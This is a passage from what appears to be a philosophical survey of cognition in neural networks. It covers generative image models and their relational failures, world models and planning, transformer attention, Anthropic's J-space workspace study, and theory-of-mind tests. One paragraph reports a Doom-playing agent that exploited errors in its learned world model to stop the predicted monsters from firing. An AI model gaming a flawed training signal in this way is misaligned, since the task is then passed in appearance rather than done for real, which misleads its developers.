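4. An engineer could build a network with a unit for "Sam trusts Mary" and none for "Mary trusts Sam". Nothing about networks as such makes the two abilities go together.
5. So if a network is systematic, that is either an accident or the result of its implementing a system of symbols. In the second case, the theory of symbols explains its thinking and the network is only the hardware.

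Step 4 is true, but training can produce what the design does not guarantee. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages, and it then interpreted new combinations of made-up words about as systematically as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this network had learned to implement symbols. McGrath and Russin answer that such an implementation need not be "mere". Researchers who study it might discover which operations it uses to combine symbols and whether a learner needs any of them from the start. The objection is strongest against researchers who hoped that networks would let psychologists do without symbols and syntax altogether.

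### Pictures from a latent space

In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner compiles a longer list of tasks from Fodor's book. A mind must produce examples of a category, combine simple ideas into new ones, make decisions based on simulated experience, and distinguish thoughts that merely cause one another from thoughts whose meanings are connected. He argues that generative networks already do the first without magic or innate concepts and are making impressive progress on the second.

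Generative networks reverse the abstraction that an image classifier performs. They start from a point in a latent space, where each point is a list of numbers the network uses internally, and fill in details such as the angle of a bell and the light falling on it.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to do this through a contest between two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The detector receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and gives each a probability D of being real. The contest is about this total:

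V = average of log D(real picture) + average of log(1 − D(generated picture))

Training adjusts the detector to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the detector gives every real picture a 0.9 probability of being real and every generated one 0.1, V is about −0.21. If the generator improves until the detector can do no better than give every picture 0.5, V falls to about −1.39. The generator never receives a real picture, and it improves only because backpropagation through the detector determines how to change the generator's weights.

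A variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder assigns each picture a small region of the latent space, and the decoder has to reconstruct the picture from a random point in that region. Training reduces this error:

error = difference between picture and reconstruction + departure of the regions from a standard bell curve

With only the first term, the encoder could give each picture its own isolated point, and the points in between might decode into nonsense. The second term makes the encoder spread each picture over a region that overlaps with others, so engineers can choose a new point and usually get a plausible new picture.

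Directions in a latent space can also have a meaning. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues took the average point for pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions, added the average for men with neutral expressions, and got pictures of smiling men. Buckner adds that moving along a "rotation" direction can turn an object through angles not in the training pictures. He also tried Hume's examples, including the New Jerusalem and "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants". The resulting pictures had recognisable features of each and looked dreamlike.

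Langland-Hassan thinks such processing might even count as mental imagery. Bence Nanay defines imagery as perceptual processing without a matching stimulus to the senses, and Langland-Hassan suggests that generators reuse networks that first learned to perceive. That suggestion does not fit GANs very well, because the detector learned from real pictures and the generator is a separate network. It fits diffusion models better, including DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, they give the same network pure noise, which it removes a little at a time, guided by a written description called a prompt.

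A generated image of a bell meets the first criterion, because no bell was in front of the system, and often meets the second. But an image generator makes no decisions that depend on its pictures. It meets the fourth criterion only trivially. It can't mistake its picture for the real world, because it doesn't keep track of what the real world is like.

### From a bell to food

Weiskopf objects that Buckner's GANs don't explain what Fodor wanted explained, which is how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food. A GAN goes from the category of bells to a picture of a bell, which is like obeying the instruction "Picture a bell". A mind could be excellent at picturing bells without this ever leading it to think of food.

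This is a good objection to Buckner's use of GANs, but he could answer this first problem with a different network. If food regularly follows a bell in a network's training, training changes the weights so that "bell" makes "food" more likely. The past then affects the next thought through the weights, and the idea of a bell needs no label. Language models do this with every token. Weiskopf notes that Fodor himself distinguished Hume's position from the solutions that connectionists and believers in symbols could offer.

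That would explain association, but not yet reasoning. The word "salt" makes people think of pepper out of habit. The thought that it is raining leads them to think that the street is wet because the first thought is a reason to believe the second. Accounting for this difference is the last task on Buckner's list. We can't tell from the strength of a connection in a network alone whether it reflects a habit or a reason.

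### The cube behind the sphere

The second problem is easiest to see with vectors. Suppose that a network represents "cube" as (1, 0, 0), "behind" as (0, 1, 0) and "sphere" as (0, 0, 1), and represents a phrase by adding its words:

cube + behind + sphere = (1, 1, 1)

sphere + behind + cube = (1, 1, 1)

The two sums are equal whatever vectors are chosen, because the order of addition makes no difference. A generator that received only the sum could draw a cube and a sphere, but the sum would not determine which belongs at the back. For the same reason, the sum would not distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere.

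One remedy is to change each vector according to the word's role before adding them. If the network doubles the vector of whichever object is behind, the first phrase becomes (2, 1, 1) and the second (1, 1, 2). Transformers can learn to do something similar because they receive information about each word's position, but only if word order matters in training. OpenAI's CLIP, which DALL-E 2 used to connect words with pictures, learned by matching pictures to their captions. If the other captions are about dogs and mountains, a network can find the caption about the cube and the sphere without encoding which is behind.

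Weiskopf collects evidence that this is roughly what happened. Martha Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP and found that it was right more than 92% of the time about a single object, such as a red cube. With two objects, it was right about 31% of the time on new combinations. On new relations, such as "cube behind cylinder", it scored 0%, which is worse than guessing. Amita Kamath and colleagues tried arithmetic on CLIP's vectors for pictures. "Mug on table" minus "mug under table" plus "bowl under table" should be close to "bowl on table", but it rarely was.

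DALL-E 2 had similar trouble. Marcus and Davis (2022) observed in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* that a feature mentioned in the caption usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but not always on the right object. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, then tested the model systematically with 75 simple prompts using 15 relations, such as "on", "under" and "helping". They collected 18 pictures for each prompt and had 169 people judge the resulting 1,350 pictures. Average agreement that a picture matched its prompt was 22.2%.

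Success also varied between prompts. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but struggled with a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it had been trained on many pictures of spoons in cups but had not learned what "in" and "on" mean. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect this of a system that can have one thought without being able to have related ones.

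### How later models do

Some of this evidence is now out of date. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave DALL-E 3 largely the same prompts, and it did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation both studies tested. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%. But agreement fell when the researchers reversed the roles, for example asking for a rabbit chasing a tiger. It was also low for most prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder".

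Progress since then is harder to measure, partly because the tests become outdated. The best score on GenEval, a widely used test of whether pictures match simple descriptions, was 0.61 in 2023, and recent models score about 0.90. GenEval's software can also reject good pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. But an easy test can hide weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scores 0.84 on GenEval but, according to *SpatialReward* (2026), only 0.37 on a harder set that also covers depth, the direction objects face and the placement of text.

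Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, looked for the limits of current models with 801 deliberately difficult prompts. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Some of the systems were language models that wrote a program to draw the picture, and in one case a language model rewrote the prompt before an image model drew it. These are the percentages of pictures that passed:

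| System | All prompts | Prompts that need a calculation | Space and three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro, the best image model | 23.9 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing a program | 40.5 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

The researchers chose hard prompts, so the low scores do not show how these models handle ordinary requests. The differences between the rows are more informative. A language model can work out which faces the 23 dice should show and add this to the prompt, so that the image model only has to draw them. Working this out is closer to supposition than to imagery. It helps greatly with calculations but didn't help with space, perhaps because it is hard to describe in words how a scene should look in perspective.

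The best results in the test, including GPT-6 Astra's, came from systems that wrote programs to draw the images. A program that draws a cube behind a sphere contains separate symbols for the cube, the sphere and their positions, and swapping the two positions puts the sphere at the back. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this kind of structure was necessary. But Astra is itself a network that learned to write such programs, and nobody has shown that it uses similar symbols internally when it writes them.

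Weiskopf concluded from the older failures that these networks could not combine ideas properly and therefore could not explain how people do. The first conclusion now needs qualifying, since image models handle single relations much more easily than they did. The second holds up better because, as he points out, an empiricist explanation needs training data that resemble human experience, and a child learns what "behind" means without hundreds of millions of captions.

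Video models have to depict events accurately, as well as scenes. In 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues showed several of them the start of films of simple physical events, such as objects colliding, and compared their continuations with what really happened. How realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with how accurate they were. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a newer model, Veo 3, could solve some mazes by generating a video of an object moving through them. This is more like the shopper turning the sofa in her mind, because the answer comes from simulating a movement. But the researchers set the problem and read the answer off the video, so Veo 3 had no decision to make.

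### Planning inside a learned world

Other networks simulate events in order to act. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a certain action. By feeding each prediction back in, the agent can generate a whole imagined sequence, called a rollout, and add up the rewards that the model predicts:

value of a rollout = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

γ again makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one route earns 1 point immediately and nothing after that, while another earns nothing for two steps and then 5 points. If γ is 0.9, the first route is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9² × 5, or 4.05, so the agent should take the second even if it has never tried it.

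Buckner compares Hume's account with DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents of 2017. DeepMind tested them on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. Before each move, the agent uses a world model to generate short rollouts, which predict what would follow from its possible moves, and another network summarises these rollouts. The agent chooses its move using the summaries and the actual screen. It solved more puzzles than similar agents without rollouts, and it still performed fairly well with a poor world model because it had learned how much to rely on the predictions.

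That last result is relevant to the fourth criterion. An agent that treated every prediction as fact would perform badly with a poor model, especially over long rollouts. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, all the steps in a 15-step rollout will be right only about 46% of the time.

A world model's mistakes can also mislead an agent during training. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom. A variational autoencoder compressed each screen, a second network predicted the next compressed screen, and a small third network chose the moves. The agent practised entirely inside the predicted game. At first it found a way of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, but this did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions more random so that such tricks no longer helped. After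 that change, the agent's skill carried over to the real game.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also learns from rollouts. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without human games to copy. But it uses its rollouts for practice, and when it plays, it picks each move from learned habits without first generating possible futures. It is like a footballer who rehearses penalties in her head the night before and then shoots without thinking. Her rehearsal was imagination and affected her shot, but she did not imagine anything when she chose where to aim.

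MuZero, by contrast, explores possible futures before every move, so it directly meets the criterion of use in choice. It also meets the fourth criterion non-trivially, because after each exploration it returns to the actual position and does not treat the explored moves as having happened. It probably has no imagery, since its training requires it to predict rewards, good moves and results, but not what the board looks like. On Langland-Hassan's account, a lack of imagery is no obstacle to imagining, because working out what would happen if one moved a piece is already a large part of it.

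Rollouts therefore meet the four criteria better than generated pictures do, at least when an agent uses them to choose what to do. They also come closer to solving Fodor's first problem, because a world model predicts what would follow from a situation. They help less with his second problem, because MuZero can evaluate positions it has never encountered, but only ones that the rules of its game allow. Someone who knows chess can also imagine a game in which the pawns move backwards.

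Interactive world generators are less limited in this way. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore for a few minutes, generating each new view in response to the user's movements. Its designers also let a separate agent pursue goals in these scenes. The agent makes choices, but it receives the scenes as it would receive pictures from a camera, so they are its surroundings, not something it imagines. The agent would be imagining the scenes if it could use the generator to try out an action before deciding whether to take it in a world it tracked separately.

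## Attention

An agent such as MuZero cannot simulate the results of every possible action, so it has to select the promising ones. People similarly have to select from what they see and hear. Someone reading on a train ignores the conversation behind her, though she may look up if somebody says her name. Psychologists call this selection attention, and engineers gave the same name to an operation in transformers. Shevlin and Halina advised researchers to use psychological terms of this kind with care.

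### What the formula computes

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in its text. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a token's query encodes what information would be useful at that position, its key encodes what information the position offers, and its value is the information itself. The layer then calculates:

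output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one query, key or value per row. The small T means that K is turned on its side, so that QKᵀ contains a score for every query with every key. To get a score, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The letter d stands for how many numbers a key contains. Softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1:

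weight of token i = e^(score i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the text is "Mary gave the dog a bone because it", and the layer is working on "it". To keep the sum short, suppose that only three earlier words matter:

| Word | Score after dividing by √d | e^(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| bone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Mary | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The output for "it" is 0.67 times the value of "dog", plus 0.24 times the value of "bone", plus 0.09 times the value of "Mary". The formula never wholly excludes a word, because e raised to any power is greater than zero. (Language models do exclude words that come later in the text, since otherwise they could copy the answer during training.)

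Dividing by √d stops the weights from becoming too lopsided. If d is 64, the scores before division were 16, 8 and 0, and without the division "dog" would have received a weight of 0.9997. Small changes in the scores would then hardly affect the output, so training would adjust the scores very little.

Each layer performs this calculation many times in parallel, each time with different learned tables. Engineers call each of these calculations a head. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all.

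### What attention is supposed to be

William James wrote in 1890 that attention "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". A single attention head partly fits this description, because its weights add up to 1 and "dog" can gain weight only if other words lose it. But another head may draw mainly on "Mary" at the same time, so the network as a whole may not have withdrawn from anything. James also thought that attention concentrates consciousness, and the formula for the weights is not evidence either way about that.

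Donald Broadbent argued in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that we need to withdraw from some things because the brain can identify only a little at once, so a filter has to keep the rest out. In experiments by Colin Cherry, people heard a different message in each ear and repeated one of them aloud. They often failed to notice when the other message changed from English to German. Later experiments showed that some people hear their own name in the message they are ignoring, and Anne Treisman concluded that the filter weakens ignored messages rather than blocking them. So the weight of 0.09 on "Mary" is no reason to deny that a head attends.

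A better reason to doubt that transformers attend, on Broadbent's account, is that they have no obvious shortage of capacity for a filter to manage, because they score every permitted pair of tokens. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, note that animals behave as if their memory and control systems had limited capacity, and hope that future networks will account for this. Each GPT-3 head does have a limit, since it must compress what it draws from up to 2,048 tokens into 128 numbers, but the model has thousands of heads, and they all run for every token.

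Wayne Wu thinks that selecting something to guide an action is enough for attending to it. A woman at a buffet could reach for any of forty dishes with either hand, and to take the soup she must let that dish guide the movement of one hand. If "dog" leads a model to continue with "was hungry", the model has arguably selected "dog" to guide its output. Whether it thereby attends to the word depends on whether producing a token is an action, and so on whether a model acts at all. An attention head certainly doesn't act, so on Wu's account only the whole system could attend.

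Christopher Mole also denies that attention is a component. In *Attention Is Cognitive Unison* (2011), he compares it with an orchestra playing in unison, which no single instrument can do. On his account, people do a task attentively if they understand what they are doing and none of the mental resources they could use for it is being used for something else. By this standard, a layer cannot be attention, but a whole network might still perform a task attentively. It would be hard to tell whether it did, because an ordinary transformer runs all its layers for each token, however easy the task.

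Sebastian Watzl argues that attention is the activity of ordering one's mental life by priority, as when a listener puts the saxophone in the foreground and the piano in the background. Attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 also put tokens in order, but GPT-3 produces 9,216 such orderings at each position, whereas Watzl's account requires something closer to a single ordering for each subject.

Carolyn Dicey Jennings takes attention to be mental selection under the subject's control, so competition between stimuli is not enough. Jelle Bruineberg's account has a similar consequence. *LLMs lack latent attention?* (Hicks, 2026) describes it as the view that our ability to focus on some things and ignore others depends on our goals and other interests. The formula for attention in language models contains neither a subject nor interests, so anyone who thinks a language model attends in Jennings's or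 Bruineberg's sense would have to find them elsewhere in the system.

### Many selections at once

A reader's attention moves along the line, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt together, each with its own query. An attention head also can't decide to select something else. But Robert Desimone and John Duncan argued in 1995 that objects compete in many parts of the visual system at once, and that attention is the outcome of this competition. If they are right, the number of heads isn't a decisive objection to the claim that transformers attend. However, the brain's competitions tend to settle on the same object, and nothing in the attention formula makes the heads agree.

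The lack of voluntary control does not settle the matter either, unless one shares Jennings's view, since a loud bang gets our attention whether we like it or not. What a head selects also depends on the task, because its queries and keys come from vectors that earlier layers have already changed in light of the surrounding text. "Mary" may get a high score when the question is who owned the bone, but not when it is which animal was hungry. Training has shaped the tables so that the selection is usually useful. A head is therefore much more than a fixed filter, but a good search engine also selects what is relevant to a request, and few people would say that it pays attention.

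### Do the weights explain the output?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace objected to explaining a network's answers by listing the words with the highest attention weights, as many researchers had done. Such explanations assume that the weights record what the network relied on. Jain and Wallace tested networks that read a text, weighted its words in a single attention layer and then classified it, for example as a good or bad film review. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the answer. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that gave almost the same answer. In one review, the network had put most of its weight on "waste", but it reached the same verdict with the weight on words unrelated to quality.

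Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, although a network learns its weights together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter found it harder to train whole networks to give similar answers with different weights. A simpler network also did better when given the original weights than when given these different ones, so the original weights contained information about the task. On some collections of texts, however, networks that weighted all words equally did just as well, so the weights had little to explain in those cases.

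Attention weights can be a useful clue to what caused an answer, but they do not show it by themselves. They are even harder to interpret in a transformer, because an earlier layer may have put information about Mary into the vector at "dog". A large weight may also multiply a value that makes little difference to the answer.

Intervening on a model is more informative. If "Higgins" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head predicts "Higgins" when "Mrs" occurs again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to the vector at "Higgins" the information that the preceding word was "Mrs". When "Mrs" recurs, the induction head's query matches the key at "Higgins", and the head copies the name forward. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic disabled induction heads in small transformers and found that the models' predictions improved much less with additional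 preceding text. They also altered the design of one-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, so that they could. These models began to benefit from longer texts as models with more layers do. For large models, the evidence that induction heads have this effect was only correlational.

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova later disabled a small share of the induction heads in two larger models, and the models' performance on abstract pattern puzzles fell close to chance. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2025 that a different group of heads mattered more for learning from examples in a prompt, especially in larger models. These heads encode what task the examples illustrate, and many of them had been induction heads earlier in training. So researchers can show, without relying on the weights alone, that some heads select information that the model then uses.

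### A model of one's own attention

According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain also needs a rough model of what it is attending to and what that attention does in order to control its attention. Similarly, it keeps a rough model of where an arm is in order to move it well. Graziano also makes the bolder claim that when people say they are conscious, they are reporting the contents of this model of attention, which leaves out the mechanics and depicts attention as a kind of inner grasp. One can accept the claim about control without accepting the claim about consciousness.

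Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim about control in 2021. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to catch a falling ball. The network's visual input was clear only inside a movable window, its "spotlight", and noisy elsewhere. In one version, the network also received a simple map of where the spotlight was. With the map, it learned to keep the spotlight on the ball and catch it. When the researchers switched the map off after training, its performance collapsed. A network that never had the map learned poorly, although its other inputs contained enough information in principle.

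The experiment shows that such a map can help, but not that a network would develop one by itself, because Wilterson and Graziano supplied it. Lotta Piefke and colleagues therefore gave a similar agent spare capacity that it could use for anything. The agent came to use this capacity to track its own spotlight, and this tracking helped more when the spotlight's position was harder to work out from the agent's input. This is good evidence for Graziano's modest claim, at least in simple agents. A head in a transformer needs such a map less, because it doesn't have to move a window to reach an earlier token.

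### A workspace inside a language model

By some accounts, the formula involves neither a shortage nor a single ordering, but a trained network's use of it might involve both. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace" from which all of them can draw. The theory is about which information is conscious, but it also includes an account of what attention selects information for.

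The researchers, who work at Anthropic, began with what a model is disposed to say. For each layer they calculated how a tiny change in a token's vector would change the network's final vectors, at that token and at all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This average, J, gives a list of words for any vector h in that layer:

word scores = softmax(W × J × h)

W is the model's own table for turning its final vectors into token scores. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers. The top words are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and the J-space is their name for the part of the model's activity that a few such words can describe.

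One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

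Other experiments come closer to attention as people ordinarily understand it. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. It did so, and halfway through the word "crookedly" the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A topic appeared less often when they told Claude to ignore it than when they told it to concentrate on it. But the topic still appeared more often than when they said nothing about it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

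The J-space also seems selective. A model that continues a text with lines of equal length must keep track of how many characters it has written, but the lens showed these numbers only when the researchers asked for the count. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. So the model used the same information in two ways, and only the more flexible use depended on the J-space.

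Some of this looks like the beginning of an attention schema. While Claude was copying the sentence and thinking of fruit, the lens also showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". When Claude was told not to think of something, words for failure often appeared, including "damn". These words were much rarer in the same model before it was trained to be an assistant. But a word for concentrating doesn't show that Claude has a model that controls its concentration. When Wilterson and Graziano switched off their agent's map, the agent lost control of its spotlight. The comparable test here would be to remove "focused" and see whether "orange" fades. Gurnee and colleagues also grant that "damn" may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

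### How limited, and how widely shared?

The evidence for sharing is fairly strong. Replacing "France" with "China" could change a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, although these swaps worked less well for some other subjects, such as numbers. The researchers also found a small group of heads that pass on the contents of the J-space especially well. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the model's activity and asked the model what it had detected. It named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they disabled these heads. Disabling the same number of other heads had no such effect.

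The limit is less clear. About 25 of the lens's words are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* questions how the company arrived at its limit of "a few dozen" concepts. The researchers added words to their description of a vector until another word improved it no more than a random direction would, so the number depends partly on the method, and it isn't a count of ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in any layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 were soon present, including many it had not reached. It was apparently representing the category, not remembering the items. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

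The outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond were impressed by the results but raised doubts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and their colleagues point out that human working memory holds only three or four items, though they think several of the 25 words may describe one idea. They had proposed testing whether two mental tasks would interfere with each other in Claude, as they do in people. Claude could hold two concepts at once, but it got worse at arithmetic when it also had to think of something else. The effect was moderate, and Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether the limit resembles ours.

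Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same commentary, suspect that the limit may be higher than the lens indicates, because the lens cannot show a concept for which the model has no single token. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which representations compete for entry and influence what enters next. The model might have one mechanism that makes information available for arithmetic and another that makes it available for story-writing, with little connection between them. In that case, researchers would still not have found the single shared resource that Broadbent's account needs or the single ordering that Watzl's needs.

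Information that drops out of Claude's J-space is also easier to recover than information blocked by Broadbent's filter. If you ignore the message in your left ear, most of it is soon gone for good. But a word that has dropped out of the J-space is still available, because the attention layers can draw on the vectors at any earlier position. The limit therefore applies to what the model is using at one position and hardly restricts what it can retrieve.

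The results may also not hold for other models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another of the invited commentators, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He had moderate success in getting it to hold a topic in mind, but the results on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed to replicate. He says his own mistakes or the weaker model could explain this. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical, and in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. A related worry about attention is that the researchers defined the J-space by what the model is disposed to say, so its contents should be expected to match what the model reports. Better evidence comes from results that the definition does not guarantee, such as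 a change in the model's count of legs when "spider" is exchanged for "ant".

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so their experiments do not explain how selection works. They can show that "orange" is there when Claude is told to think of fruit and absent otherwise, but not which parts of the network put it there. If the same parts also brought in the length of a line when someone asked for it, Butlin's unified stream would become much more plausible. If disabling them affected only representations of fruit, the model would have many small selection processes and nothing that coordinates them.

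## Social cognition

To deal with people, a system has to take into account the information they have, which may differ from its own. Suppose Mary goes pale on a ferry. A steward who has watched many pale passengers may predict that she will soon rush to the nearest door, without thinking about her mind. If he realises that she believes the door leads to the deck, when it leads to a cupboard, he is representing her mental state. If his own stomach turns as he looks at her, he is sharing her feeling. If he brings her water because he wants her to feel better, he cares about her.

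These abilities can occur separately. A pickpocket may know what Mary is thinking about without caring about her. A newborn who cries when another baby cries may share a feeling without understanding it. "Theory of mind" and "mindreading" refer to representing mental states, and nearly all tests of social cognition in language models focus on this ability.

### Four accounts of mindreading

According to theory-theory, we understand others by means of a rough theory of how minds work, which includes generalisations such as "people look for a thing where they believe it is". We can use the theory forwards, to predict an action from a belief, or backwards, to infer a belief from an action. Hu and colleagues note that psychologists have expressed the backward inference in terms of probability:

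P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) ÷ P(action)

Suppose John is looking for his cat, and we think it 20% likely that he believes the cat is in the basket. If he believes this, he will go to the basket 90% of the time; if he doesn't, he will go there 10% of the time. When we see him go to the basket, the probability that he has the belief rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A machine that read minds this way would need an internal model of how perception, belief and desire produce action, and would have to apply it to combinations of these that it had never encountered.

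Simulation theorists think we understand other people by using our own minds as a model. We imagine having another person's beliefs and desires, let our own decision-making run, and expect them to do what we would do. To do the same, a machine would need its own decision-making process that it could run on someone else's information. AlphaZero does this within a game, because its search uses one network to choose both its own moves and its opponent's. It will mispredict an opponent who plays very differently. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends simulation as a starting point for a machine that has no information yet about the agent it has met. Van Duijn and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a language model could simulate others, since it has no body or emotional life, but they see a parallel to simulation in the way models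 write as a character.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill think that people have two systems for mindreading: a slow one that represents beliefs as such, and a fast one that tracks something simpler, which they call registration. The fast one may be present in infants and some animals. A person registers an object at the place where she last encountered it, and the fast system predicts that she will look for it there. If somebody moves John's cat while he is out, the system correctly predicts that he will look for it where he last saw it. But suppose Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, has just seen Clark Kent walk into a phone box. The system would wrongly predict that she will look for Superman there, because the two are the same person. To have this minimal form of mindreading, a machine would need only to record who last encountered what and where, separately from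 where things really are.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks such accounts make us too much like detached observers. On his view, we usually see that somebody is angry from her face and posture, and we respond to her as she responds to us. We theorise or simulate only when she puzzles us. Gallagher would learn very little about a machine from a written test about Sam and a bag of popcorn. He would want the machine to take part in such exchanges and adjust to the other person from moment to moment, which may require a body.

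### A problem from chimpanzee research

In experiments around 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal preferred food that its rival could not see. It may have understood what its rival could see, or it may just have learned to avoid food that a dominant chimpanzee has faced.

Daniel Povinelli argued that this problem is general. A mindreader has to work out what others see or believe from things it can observe, such as where their faces point. A behaviour-reader could use the same observations to predict directly what others will do next. So a behaviour-reader could in principle pass any test that a mindreader can.

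The behaviour-reading explanation becomes less plausible as the successes become more varied. Suppose there are four ways of learning what is in a bag and five things a person might do as a result. A behaviour-reader needs a separate rule for each of the 20 pairings. A mindreader needs only nine connections, four from evidence to belief and five from belief to action, and can also handle a pairing it has never observed. Success with unfamiliar pairings is therefore good evidence of mindreading, though never conclusive, because a behaviour-reader might happen to have a suitable rule.

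A cleverer control relies on the animal's own experience. Cecilia Heyes suggested letting chimpanzees wear two kinds of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. The chimpanzees would then watch people wearing them. They would know from experience which goggles block the view, but they couldn't have learned a rule about how people behave in them, because they would never have seen anyone wear them before. In a similar experiment in 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let some great apes find out that a barrier was opaque, and others that an identical-looking one was see-through. The apes then watched a film in which somebody moved an object while an actor was behind the barrier. Those who had learned that the barrier was opaque tended to look where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. A determined sceptic could still say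 that these apes had learned a rule from their own behaviour behind the barrier.

An invented word could serve as the goggles in a test of a language model. The prompt might say that "dorrin" is a cloth that looks solid in photographs but that anyone nearby can see through. Later in the prompt, Sam finds a dorrin bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Stories about transparent bags in the training data would help the model less, because it would have to combine a new fact about the cloth with what follows from seeing. Pang and colleagues want researchers who test language models to learn from animal research in this way and to check for explanations such as associative learning. They acknowledge that Morgan's Canon, the rule of preferring lower processes to higher ones, may lack justification.

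### The mislabelled bag and its variations

Psychologists test mindreading with false beliefs because a child can predict what someone with a true belief will say just by knowing the facts. If Sam is wrong about what is in a bag, the child must keep Sam's belief separate from what is really there to predict what she will say.

Ullman and others criticised the first version of Kosinski's study, and he made his tests stricter. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, describes the final design. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Half were about containers with the wrong label and half about objects that somebody moves while their owner is away. Each task had one story with a false belief and three in which a small change makes the belief true:

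| Story | What is in the bag | What Sam should believe is in it |
|---|---|---|
| The label says "chocolate" and Sam does not look inside | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | Popcorn |
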